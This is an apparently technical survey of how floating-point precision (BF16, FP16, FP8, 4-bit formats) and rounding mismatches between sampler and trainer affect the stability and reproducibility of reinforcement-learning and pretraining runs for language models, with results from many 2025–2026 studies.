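Qi and colleagues argue that all these corrections treat a symptom and that BF16 is the root cause. They propose running both programs in the finer FP16 format. They sampled 32 responses to each question in two mathematics competitions, rescored them with the trainer, and found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

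The trainer uses loss scaling to keep small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16. It multiplies the loss by a large factor S before the backward pass, which makes every gradient S times larger, then divides the gradients by S before updating the weights. Current software raises S while no gradient overflows and lowers it when one does. All the GPUs in a run must use the same S, so they have to synchronise before each update. Loss scaling doesn't help with values in the forward pass that exceed FP16's maximum, and Qi and colleagues concede that overflow could cause difficulties in extremely large models.

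One sanity test for training methods uses problems that a sound algorithm should be able to master completely. The set contains the 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 20–80% of 40 attempts. An algorithm passes if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%.

In BF16, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% on the training problems in one RL framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Token-level truncation reached 82% and 88%, then also collapsed. Sequence-level masking stayed stable and reached 95%, with 34% on AIME 2024. In FP16, a basic policy gradient with unmodified importance weights reached 99% on the training problems and 39% on AIME 2024. The choice of algorithm made almost no difference in FP16, as one would expect if FP16 left little for the corrections to fix.

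Qi and colleagues also found an advantage for FP16 in a dense model with 14 billion weights, a mixture-of-experts model trained with three different algorithms, and a model derived from Llama, which became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps, but the FP16 run did not.

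FP16 often helps, but later results show that it does not guarantee stability. Zhong and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Dirhoussi and colleagues also found that FP16 made training more stable. But when Zhang and colleagues switched their Qwen3-4B-Base run to FP16, it collapsed much as it had in BF16. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 improved on the uncorrected runs by at most 0.3 points. Qi and colleagues had themselves seen occasional numerical spikes in FP16 in one of their two frameworks, the one Zhang and colleagues used.

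### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers lower the learning rate before the collapse begins. They justify this with a standard bound on what one update achieves. Let g be the true gradient, b the bias in its estimate, V the variance of the estimate, η the learning rate, and L a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For a simple gradient step, the expected gain in reward is at least

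η g·(g + b) − (Lη²/2)(|g + b|² + V).

Halving the learning rate η halves the first term but quarters the second, so a lower rate helps when noise dominates. It cannot help if bias makes the average update point away from the true gradient, because the first term is then negative at any learning rate.

It is hard to know when to start the remedy. The number of passes through the data was a poor guide, because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed no sooner than a run on all of them. Response length was a better guide, because responses suddenly lengthened around step 110 for Qwen3-4B-Base and step 90 for Qwen3-8B-Base, long before accuracy fell.

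Zhang and colleagues' schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 steps only postponed it. For the larger model, 160 steps worked best, and accuracy on AIME 2024 declined with 204 steps. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which responses lengthen. They derived this factor from only two models trained on the same data, so it may not apply to other models.

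The schedule also stabilised runs with token-level masking and runs with FP16, which had both collapsed at a constant learning rate. Token-level truncation had already prevented collapse, but adding the schedule raised accuracy further and reduced the spikes in the mismatch.

### Rounding in the same places

Two programs that both use BF16 can round at different points in a calculation. Suppose a layer applies an operation f and then g, and let R stand for rounding to BF16. If each operation has its own kernel, the first kernel writes a BF16 result to memory, and the layer computes R(g(R(f(x)))). A compiler can fuse the two into one kernel that keeps the intermediate value in FP32 and computes R(g(f(x))). The two BF16 results can differ. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) calls this a rounding-location mismatch.

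They first tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on Qi and colleagues' sanity-test problems. The sampler (vLLM) and the trainer (Hugging Face software) each ran either compiled, with fused kernels, or eager, with separate ones. Training was stable when both used the same mode, but in both mismatched combinations accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The default setup is mismatched, since vLLM compiles the model and the Hugging Face trainer does not.

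Compiling the trainer would be one solution, but compilation takes time and may have to start again whenever the length of the responses changes. Ke and colleagues looked for the specific places where fusion moves the rounding, and found three in Qwen models:

- the RoPE path, which encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, and in some models normalises them first;
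- SwiGLU, which multiplies two branches of each feed-forward layer together;
- the addition of a layer's output to its input, followed by RMSNorm.

They changed only the trainer, which kept the intermediate values at these places in FP32 and still rounded each final output to BF16. The table shows the effect on the KL divergence per token, in units of 0.0001, with the weights and responses held fixed.

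| Places aligned with the sampler | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| RoPE path | 5.10 (−22.1%) | 7.19 (−3.4%) | 3.42 (−8.9%) |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| Addition and RMSNorm | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| All three | 4.87 (−25.5%) | 6.77 (−9.1%) | 3.29 (−12.5%) |

Extra precision did not always bring the programs closer. Aligning SwiGLU alone increased the divergence in two of the three models.

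The effect on training was much larger than one would expect from these figures. Ke and colleagues trained the three models and Qwen3-4B-Base with ordinary GRPO and no correction for the mismatch. All four collapsed with default settings, but remained stable when only the RoPE path was aligned, when all three places were aligned, and when the sampler matched the trainer exactly. The result held when they retrained the DeepSeek model on a second mathematics dataset. Aligning the RoPE path added 0.9–2.0% to the trainer's computing time and needed no more memory, while aligning all three places added 5.3–10.9% to computing time.

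Nobody knows why a 3.4% reduction in KL divergence is enough. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the updates more than errors elsewhere. They looked at where values fall between neighbouring BF16 numbers, because evenly spread values give rounding errors that average to zero. In all three places, the values clustered far more than in the outputs of matrix multiplication or attention, so their rounding errors may not cancel. But the clustering was strongest in the additions before RMSNorm, so it doesn't explain why aligning the RoPE path alone was enough. They tested only Qwen models on mathematical tasks, so developers of other models would have to find the relevant places themselves.

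### What causes the collapse?

Qi and colleagues attribute the collapse to a coarse number format, and Ke and colleagues attribute it to rounding in different places. Zhang and colleagues think the optimisation process causes it by driving the weights into regions where small numerical errors have large effects.

Several results fit more than one of these explanations. The success of FP16 fits the first two, because finer rounding reduces the error at every point where the programs differ. A lower learning rate should help whenever errors build up over many updates, whatever their source. All three explanations are also consistent with the mismatch growing before a collapse, which several groups have observed. The experiments below distinguish between them better.

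| Experiment | Outcome | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler and trainer both eager, both in BF16 (Ke and colleagues) | Stable | Coarse rounding is enough to cause collapse |
| Sampler and trainer both in FP16 (Zhang and colleagues) | Collapsed | A finer format is enough to prevent it |
| Exact agreement in BF16, learning rate unchanged (Zhong and colleagues; Ke and colleagues) | Stable | Optimisation causes collapse without any mismatch |
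| RoPE path aligned, KL divergence only 3.4% lower (Ke and colleagues) | Stable | The average size of the mismatch decides the outcome |
| FP32 sampler, BF16 trainer (Qi and colleagues) | Stable | The programs must round in the same places |

The runs with exact agreement are the strongest evidence, because they removed only the disagreement between the programs, kept the coarse format and the learning rate, and did not collapse. In those set-ups, the collapse therefore required some disagreement. Neither group repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment exactly, but Ke and colleagues included the same two base models, with the same initial learning rate but different problems.

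Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run is harder to interpret because FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it, so the remaining mismatch could have caused the collapse. Longer responses probably don't explain why the result differed from Qi and colleagues' sanity test, since both groups limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. The two studies differed in model, problems and number of updates per batch, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

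The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Qi and colleagues found that a BF16 trainer became fully stable when paired with an FP32 sampler, although generation took nearly three times as long. An ordinary BF16 trainer rounds the RoPE values to BF16 and an FP32 sampler doesn't, which is the same kind of disagreement that Ke and colleagues had to remove. Both groups used the same 1.5-billion-weight model and the same training problems. The FP32 sampler may have eliminated so much other rounding error that the remaining disagreement was harmless. If so, training can stay stable with either a small mismatch of any kind or a larger one that lacks certain harmful components.

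The KL divergence cannot identify those components, because the bias in the gradient also depends on how the differences correlate with the advantages. A change in rounding could therefore remove much of the bias while barely changing the KL divergence. Ke and colleagues' fixed-weight tests measured only the divergence. Repeating them with an added FP32 sampler, and measuring the gradient error as well, would show whether this explains both results.

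## What goes wrong when training itself uses fewer bits?

The collapses described so far came from two programs rounding differently, but rounding can also damage training within a single program. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, so 10,000 independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 100. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000 and can push the weights steadily in a wrong direction. A weight update can also be so small that rounding erases it. Coarser formats make both problems more likely, but both already occur in BF16.

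### Rounding errors that lean the same way

For more than two years, people training small GPT-2 models in BF16 reported that the loss, a measure of prediction error, suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. This happened with FlashAttention, a widely used fused attention kernel, but not with textbook attention or in FP32. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the failure to a single rounding step.

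They recorded the data from a failing run and replayed it in the same order, changing one part of the calculation at a time. Using FlashAttention in only the second layer was enough to cause the explosion, and switching only that layer to standard attention prevented it. Computing just one product within that layer in FP32 was also enough to prevent it.

That product is a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The kernel subtracts the highest attention score from all the scores and exponentiates the differences, so the highest-scoring token gets a weight of exactly 1 and the others get less. It then multiplies each value vector by its token's weight, adds the results in FP32, and rounds the total to BF16.

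The problem starts when two tokens tie for the highest score. Both get a weight of 1, so the kernel adds their BF16 values unscaled. Suppose both values lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum lies between −4 and −8, where BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so about half of such sums fall exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The standard tie rule would round some of these up and some down. But the remaining tokens also add small amounts, and their values were mostly negative in the affected positions of the vector. These additions push the total just past the halfway point, so it rounds away from zero every time.

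In Qiu and Yao's example, the total is −4.70399, slightly past the midpoint of −4.703125, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. When the two large values don't add up to a midpoint, rounding only discards the small additions, which causes a much smaller error in the other direction. The errors are therefore negative on average.

This bias reached the weights through the backward pass. For each token t, FlashAttention multiplies the attention output by its gradient, position by position, and adds the products to get a number δ_t. In the affected positions the gradient also tended to be negative, so the negative errors made δ_t too large. The resulting error in the gradient of the query weights is

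α · Σ_t (error in δ_t) · R_t,

where α is a constant and R_t is a matrix that depends on the token. If these matrices pointed in unrelated directions, their contributions would largely cancel. Qiu and Yao found that they were very similar across tokens and training steps, and that the errors in δ had a positive sum over the 100 steps they tracked before the failure. Update after update pushed the weights in the same wrong direction until the loss exploded.

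Their remedy relies on softmax giving the same probabilities whatever constant the kernel subtracts from all the scores. When a positive highest score occurs more than once, the modified kernel subtracts twice that score, so every weight falls below 1 and the products rarely land on a midpoint. With this change, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion under each of two optimizers, and a larger version did so for 100,000 steps. Since the change makes no difference in exact arithmetic, its success is good evidence that biased rounding caused the failure. The explosion also occurred on Huawei chips, but Qiu and Yao studied only GPT-2.

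### Pretraining in 8 and 4 bits

In FP8, a few extreme values can spoil pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. If a program uses one scaling factor for a whole array, the factor has to bring the largest value down to E4M3's limit of 448. *TWEO* (2025) reports a peak value of 32,361 in a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. The program would have to divide every value in the array by about 72, and any value smaller than about 0.07 would round to zero. The model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 179 in FP8 and 15 in BF16.

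Damage from training with fewer bits may take a long time to appear. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open 8-billion-weight model whose developers switched to FP8 late in pretraining. Training became 26% faster, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss rose substantially, and the developers abandoned FP8 for that run.

Such failures are now avoidable. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model in FP8 with a separate scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and NVIDIA has moved to a 4-bit format, NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable training in NVFP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens, with the last 15% of the network kept in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) switched copies of a larger model to BF16 at three points in training and found that the loss was on average less than 0.4% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16. For smaller models, *What Matters for NVFP4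 Training?* (2026) reports a remaining gap of up to 1.2%.

Gradients remain the part of training most sensitive to low precision. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) introduced a different 4-bit format into one part of training at a time and found that most of the harm came from rounding the gradients of the weights. They attribute this harm to errors with a consistent structure, as in the FlashAttention case. Small gradients can also become zero. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports about three times as many gradients of exactly zero in NVFP4 as in BF16.

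### Updates too small to register

In RL, the FP32 master weights keep small updates, but these updates can be lost when the trainer makes the BF16 copy for the sampler. Near 0.02, adjacent BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a master weight that starts on one of these numbers needs about 61 steps in one direction before the copy changes.

Gao and Gao found that only 0.4–0.5% of the BF16 weights changed per step, and they estimate that the sampler's policy reflects the master weights from 50 to 150 steps earlier. In a test on 64 logic puzzles, one training step raised an FP32 sampler's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while a BF16 sampler's accuracy stayed at 19% through three steps.

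The usual importance ratio does not reflect this delay because the trainer and sampler both compute with the same rounded copy of the weights. Gao and Gao found that their log-probabilities for a token differed by about 0.01 on average. When they compared the sampler with the FP32 master weights instead, the difference was 0.10–0.16 on mathematics problems and 0.45 on logic puzzles.

The gradient is still correct for the rounded copy, because that copy generated the responses. But the trainer applies it to master weights that have already moved away from that copy. It keeps updating them in the same direction before the earlier updates have a visible effect, like someone who keeps turning a shower tap because the water hasn't warmed up yet.

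Gao and Gao's remedy, Fair Cast, changes how the trainer makes the copy. One version uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. In the example above, a master weight that has moved by 0.000001 has about a 1 in 122 chance of being rounded up to the next BF16 number. Most weights in the copy still don't change, but across billions of weights the copy moves by the right amount on average.

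The other version, error feedback, is deterministic. For each weight, the trainer remembers the part that rounding left out and adds it next time:

q_t = round(θ_t + r_{t−1}),  r_t = θ_t + r_{t−1} − q_t.

Here θ is the master weight, q the copy and r the remainder. If a master weight stays three tenths of the way from one BF16 number to the next, the copy takes the higher value in three of every ten steps. The remainders cancel when we add the errors over the steps, so the total error never exceeds one gap between BF16 numbers.

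Both versions also require the trainer to compute its probabilities with the exact copy of the weights it sent to the sampler. Otherwise the trainer would round the master weights to the nearest BF16 numbers while the sampler used weights rounded differently, creating a new mismatch. The trainer still applies the gradient to the master weights.

Neither half of the remedy worked on its own. With error feedback but without training on the sampler's copy, all four long runs fell to zero accuracy. With stochastic rounding alone, a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61% to 13% within 19 steps. Training on the copy while still rounding to the nearest number changed nothing, because the trainer and sampler already used the same values. Raising the learning rate recovered some of the lost speed but caused two collapses on mathematics problems. An FP16 sampler would shorten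 the delay but not remove it.

Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with ordinary rounding in 25 pairs of runs with matching seeds. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. More than half of that gain came from three pairs on zebra puzzles, which require long chains of deduction. The runs with ordinary rounding collapsed on these puzzles and ended at an average of 33%. Three Fair Cast runs ended between 62% and 70%, but a fourth, which repeated one of the seeds, fell to 34% in its last 15 steps. The 6.1-point average appears to exclude that run. On school mathematics, the gain over three seeds was 5.1 points.

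In the one pair where Fair Cast did worse than ordinary rounding, the model trained with Fair Cast quickly learned to answer without reasoning and stopped improving at 52% accuracy, while ordinary rounding reached 67%. The delay under ordinary rounding had apparently kept the model from settling on that habit too early. Accuracy rose to 71% when Gao and Gao sent the sampler a running average of recent master weights, which restores a delay of a chosen length.

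The method adds less than 0.1% to the time per step. The evidence for it comes from one training program and models with at most 4 billion weights, and several comparisons used a single seed. The delay doesn't always cause a collapse, since it was probably also present in the BF16 runs that stayed stable once the trainer and sampler matched exactly.

### When the saved checkpoint is a different model

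At the end of a run, a developer may save the FP32 master weights as the finished model. These contain small updates that never reached the sampler, so the rewards never reflected their effect. Gao and Gao scored both sets of weights during nine runs with ordinary rounding. In five of them, the master weights at some stage scored at least 12 points below their BF16 copy. The largest gap was on a programming test, where the copy scored 59.8% and the master weights 9.1%.

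The gap rose and fell during training, and only two runs still had a gap of 12 points or more at the end. With Fair Cast, the two sets of weights stayed within 3 points of each other in all 12 runs.

The version users get then depends on the format in which the developer releases the model. The table shows accuracy (%) after Gao and Gao converted the same saved master weights in four ways. Countdown is an arithmetic game.

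| Training run | BF16 | FP16 | FP8, converted from BF16 | FP8, converted from FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, ordinary rounding | 58.5 | 16.5 | 60.4 | 28.1 |
| Countdown, ordinary rounding | 21.9 | 10.2 | 20.3 | 10.2 |
| Programming, Fair Cast | 64.6 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Rounding to BF16 removes the untested updates again and restores the model that was trained. FP16 is precise enough to keep most of those updates. In the first run, answers averaged 1,679 tokens with the FP16 version and 344 with the BF16 version. A developer who expects the more precise file to be safer could release a much worse model than the one that was rewarded in training.

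### Reinforcement learning with an 8-bit or 4-bit sampler

Generating responses takes most of the time in RL, so developers have a reason to run the sampler in fewer bits. In *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an FP8 sampler was 10–20% faster than a BF16 one for a dense model with 8 billion weights, and 30–50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Also storing the dense model's cached keys and values in 8 bits raised its speedup to 44%.

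Generating rollouts in FP8 increases their mismatch with a BF16 trainer. For the dense model, truncated importance weights kept accuracy close to that of an all-BF16 run. For the mixture-of-experts model, the mismatch kept growing despite the same correction, and near step 700 the KL divergence rose above 5 and accuracy dropped sharply. When Qiu and colleagues ran the trainer in FP8 too, the model learned about as well as in BF16.

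The FP8 trainer needed E5M2 instead of E4M3 for its gradients. E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, so its largest value is 57,344 instead of 448. Training with E5M2 gradients stayed stable for the whole 600-step comparison, but training with E4M3 throughout collapsed after about 500 steps. During the collapse, a growing share of the gradients in the expert layers fell outside E4M3's range.

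*QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the weights to 4 bits. The trainer rounds its weights to the sampler's 4-bit values when it computes probabilities, but computes gradients in higher precision. With this method, the same 30-billion-weight model averaged 51.2% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% when only the sampler used 4-bit weights and 52.1% in BF16. Training was 1.3 times as fast as in BF16.

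Matching the formats was only part of that method. The 4-bit sampler's long responses, mostly ones with negative advantages, sometimes degenerated into repeated, garbled tokens. Such unlikely tokens tend to have the most extreme ratios, and PPO's clipping rule sets no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative, so a few of them could dominate an update. Gu and colleagues added an upper limit and discarded whole responses whose ratios were too extreme. Without these changes, some of their runs were unstable even with matching formats.

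Using FP8 for both sampling and training can make training less stable. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with an FP8 sampler and either a BF16 trainer or one of three FP8 trainers. Training was stable with the BF16 trainer, but with each FP8 trainer, the model's output became much more random after about 100 steps and garbled responses became more common.

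Chen and colleagues also blame the clipping rule for this problem, but at its lower limit. Suppose an update has reduced the probability of a garbled token to 0.85 times its old value. The trainer should keep reducing it until the ratio of new to old probability reaches 0.8. In FP8, both probabilities contain rounding errors, so the trainer may calculate 0.79 and stop early, which penalises garbled text too little. Late in training, about 70% of wrongly clipped tokens were at the lower limit, and nearly 90% of those came from highly random responses.

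Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 eliminated the surge in randomness, which supports this explanation, but rewards fell below those of the BF16 run. The final method compares the FP8 ratios with BF16 ones every 20 steps and adjusts both limits so that clipping has about the same effect as in BF16. This restored performance to a level comparable to BF16.

The number of updates per batch may partly explain why Qiu and colleagues found FP8 on both sides more stable. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so rounding can't push it past a limit. The failure that Chen and colleagues describe can occur only in later updates on the same batch. Neither study tested this explanation.

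### Why a coarser sampler can agree better

If the trainer uses FP8, a BF16 sampler stays closer to the master weights than an FP8 sampler does, but it isn't necessarily closer to the weights the trainer uses. With a scaling factor of 1, an E4M3 trainer rounds a master weight of 1.06 to 1, because the next number up is 1.125. A BF16 sampler rounds it to 1.0625, which is 0.0625 away from the trainer's value. An E4M3 sampler with the same scaling factor also rounds it to 1 and matches the trainer. With a scaling factor of 1.08, however, an E4M3 sampler would use 1.08, which is 0.08 away. To match, the trainer and sampler need the same set of available values, and a shared 8-bit format doesn't guarantee that because the scaling factors can differ.

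More generally, let e_t and e_s be the errors that rounding causes in the outputs of the trainer and the sampler. The squared size of their difference is

|e_t − e_s|² = |e_t|² + |e_s|² − 2 e_t·e_s.

A BF16 sampler makes the sampler's error e_s small but doesn't reduce the trainer's error e_t. A sampler that rounds to the trainer's grid has a larger e_s, but many of its errors are the same as the trainer's, and the last term cancels them.

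In MXFP8, each block of 32 E4M3 numbers shares a power-of-two scaling factor. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, measured the effect by keeping the weights of Qwen3-8B fixed and changing only the formats. The table also includes the first training step of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Trainer | Sampler | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
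| Qwen3-8B | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00072 |
| Qwen3-8B | MXFP8 | BF16 | 0.00812 |
| Qwen3-8B | MXFP8 | MXFP8 in about half of the main layers' weights | 0.00726 |
| Qwen3-8B | MXFP8 | MXFP8 in all of them | 0.00682 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00174 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MXFP8 | MXFP8, same grid | 0.00446 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | FP8, different grid | 0.00921 |

Full matching reduced the divergence by only 16% compared with the BF16 sampler, and BF16 on both sides was still far more consistent. In the layers Zhang checked, the two programs' 8-bit weights were identical in every byte, so the remaining disagreement must come from elsewhere. The most likely source is the intermediate values, where small differences in attention or in the order of addition sometimes change the result of 8-bit rounding. The comparison of grids is less controlled, because the two FP8 systems also rounded intermediate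 values differently. All of these runs used one seed and lasted at most 60 steps, so they measure agreement between the programs, not the quality of the trained model.

### Faults that raise no error

After every training step, a low-bit system has to convert the new weights, send them to the sampler and rearrange them for its kernels. Zhang ran into seven faults in this process. Five were silent, meaning training finished without an error message.

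Some failures were still obvious from the results. When the sampler quantized its output layer, which computes the logits, rewards stayed at zero for all 20 steps. When another sampler received new weights but kept using old scaling factors, its accuracy was zero from the start.

Two faults were much harder to notice. One engine was set to keep the mixture-of-experts router in BF16, but it identified the router by matching part of a layer's name. In dense models, the same fragment matched a layer that holds about half of the main weights, so that layer stayed in BF16. The KL divergence remained between 0.007 and 0.010, which is normal for an 8-bit system. In the other case, the engine left expert weights in an outdated memory layout, so the experts computed wrong results. The divergence in a small test model rose to 0.047, compared with 0.037 in a system without the fault.

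An alarm on the KL divergence would therefore have missed the first problem and could hardly have identified the second. Zhang found the unquantized layer by checking the format of every weight in the running engine, after a check of the settings alone had found nothing wrong. To find the scrambled experts, Zhang ran one on random inputs and compared its output with a BF16 calculation. The relative error was 1.74, compared with about 0.05 in a working system. In the fifth silent fault, a monitoring check ran, but the logging settings suppressed its messages.

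Zhang also found an update lost to rounding in FP32. In the mixture-of-experts runs, the optimizer was supposed to apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by multiplying each weight by 1 − 0.00000001. The closest FP32 number below 1 is about 1 − 0.00000006, so the factor rounded to exactly 1. Weight decay therefore had no effect in any of these runs, including the BF16 baseline.

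## Can a reinforcement-learning run be repeated exactly?

An engineer may want to repeat a training run to find the cause of a silent fault or a reward that collapses at step 300. The second run will match the first only if the inputs, the random numbers and the order of every floating-point addition stay the same, and an RL run has many places where one of these can change.

Making a run repeatable is a separate goal from making the trainer and sampler compute the same probabilities within it, and a system can achieve either one alone. If the two programs share their forward kernels and compute identical probabilities, but the trainer's backward pass adds up gradients in whatever order the cores finish, a second run will get slightly different gradients and end with different weights. If the programs instead use different kernels, each of which always adds in one fixed order, their probabilities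 will differ at every step. But if nothing else varies, those differences will be the same in every run, so a run that collapses will collapse at the same step when repeated.

### What has to stay the same

| Source of variation | What it changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The order of the prompts and the sampled tokens | Set every seed, and tie each response's random numbers to its own request |
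| Batch composition | The order of addition in the forward pass | Batch-invariant kernels |
| Atomic additions | The order in which the backward pass adds gradients | Separate buffers, added in a fixed order |
| Communication between GPUs | The order in which their partial sums combine | Communication in a fixed order |
| Number of GPUs and division of work | Which terms each partial sum contains | The same layout, or kernels that don't depend on it |
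| Timing in asynchronous systems | Which responses the trainer receives, and which weights wrote them | Waiting for complete batches, or replaying a recorded order |
| Tools and environments | What the model reads after each action | Sealed copies or recorded replies |
| Hardware and software versions | The choice of kernels and the arithmetic inside them | The same chips and versions |

Setting the seeds does not keep two runs identical for long. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-weight model from identical weights, with the same seed, data order and code. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 arrays of weights differed by a few parts per million. After 100 steps, the relative difference was about 2%, whether or not the runs shared a machine. Two complete runs on the same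 type of GPU ended 93.5% as far apart as runs with different seeds. The researchers suspect that the backward pass of attention causes the divergence, but they did not isolate the cause.

RL training also involves sampling, and the sampler's random numbers can depend on other requests too. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested seeded sampling in SGLang's deterministic mode. A response changed in all 20 tests where a neighbouring request used greedy decoding or sampled only from the most probable tokens. It stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

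Even deterministic kernels cannot remove differences caused by timing. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the company RadixArk's description of its RL system, describes an asynchronous mode that keeps GPUs busy by having the sampler generate continuously while the trainer takes whichever groups of responses have finished. A response that takes slightly longer on a second run can therefore land in a different batch. New weights can also arrive partway through a long task, so different parts of one response may come from different versions of the model.

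Environments can vary even more. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sent the same request to a hosted language model 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 replies were correct. An RL system that uses such a service as a judge or simulated user would pass this variation into its rewards.

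A change in the input can also be mistaken for a hardware effect. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison run over two calendar days, in which up to 37.6% of prompts produced different text on different GPUs. Fixing the date eliminated these differences.

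Simpler training, in which no sampler generates new training data, can be repeated exactly. *eTracer* (2026) fixed the seeds, switched on PyTorch's strict deterministic mode and disabled one attention kernel. Repeated runs then had identical losses at every step and identical final weights, provided the GPU and software versions matched. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports the same result for a classifier of unsafe prompts, with no slowdown at that scale.

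### What current systems fix, and at what cost

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V4 models with kernels intended to make pretraining, post-training and inference agree bit for bit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels that together avoid leaving cores idle during the forward pass. One handles each request on a single core, while the other spreads the last few requests across several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first.

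The same report identifies three places where the backward pass could vary. In attention, each core now writes its share of the gradients to its own buffer, and a later step adds the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs wrote to one buffer and the positions of their data could vary, so the software now sets the order in advance. For small matrix multiplications that need split-K, the software writes out each part separately before combining them. DeepSeek calls the overhead "minimal" but gives no overall figure.

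Miles has a "true-on-policy" mode, which makes the trainer and sampler give identical probabilities to every sampled token. Both programs use the same attention kernel and batch-invariant matrix multiplication, and the trainer runs without several fused kernels. The sampler also rescores each finished response in one pass, because generating token by token can round differently from processing the whole text at once. The mode works only for the dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, and Miles blocks it for others. Generation is slower in this mode, but *Miles v0.1* does not report by how much. The mode does not address responses generated with older weights.

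Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the speed by fixing as little as possible. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine chooses among them and sets their parameters according to the current batch. Detent analyses the selection code to find the smallest set of values that, once fixed, stops the batch from influencing these choices. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the set contains three values. Detent then takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest settings for the expected traffic and keeps them fixed.

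In a test of three models, each model's 512 seeded responses repeated bit for bit when they were batched differently, and a trainer using the same kernels reproduced their probabilities. The test covered generation and scoring but not the backward pass. Xin and colleagues also ran the sanity test in which Qi and colleagues had seen BF16 training collapse. With standard kernels, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent, it reached 0.843, and training remained stable through step 600.

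Detent's guarantee doesn't hold when the number of GPUs changes. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication. This is harmless in layers where each GPU computes different outputs, but in other layers each GPU sums some of the terms for every output, and the GPUs then add their subtotals together. Moving from two GPUs to four changes which terms go into each subtotal, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. RL systems often have this mismatch because the sampler splits its matrices across GPUs and the trainer doesn't.

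Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by always summing the numbers in the same tree-shaped order. With eight blocks of products, the kernel adds neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those sums, and finally the two halves. One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute half each, and four can compute a quarter each, without changing which values are added together.

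Qwen3-8B answered competition problems under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. It gave an average of 12 different answers per problem with standard kernels, 7.9 with batch-invariant kernels, and one with tree-based kernels. In an RL test on school mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy reached 60% with standard kernels, 68% with batch-invariant kernels, and 73% with tree-based kernels.

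The measured costs depend heavily on the set-up:

| Method | Set-up | Cost relative to standard kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Detent, serving users | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100 GPUs | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Same | 1.67–10.3 times the latency per token |
| Detent, seeded RL responses | Same two models, and Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 | 8–16% lower throughput |
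| Detent, RL including training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one GPU for each program | 1.18 times the time per token |
| Tree and batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B, four H20 GPUs, 64 requests at once | 22–63% more latency |

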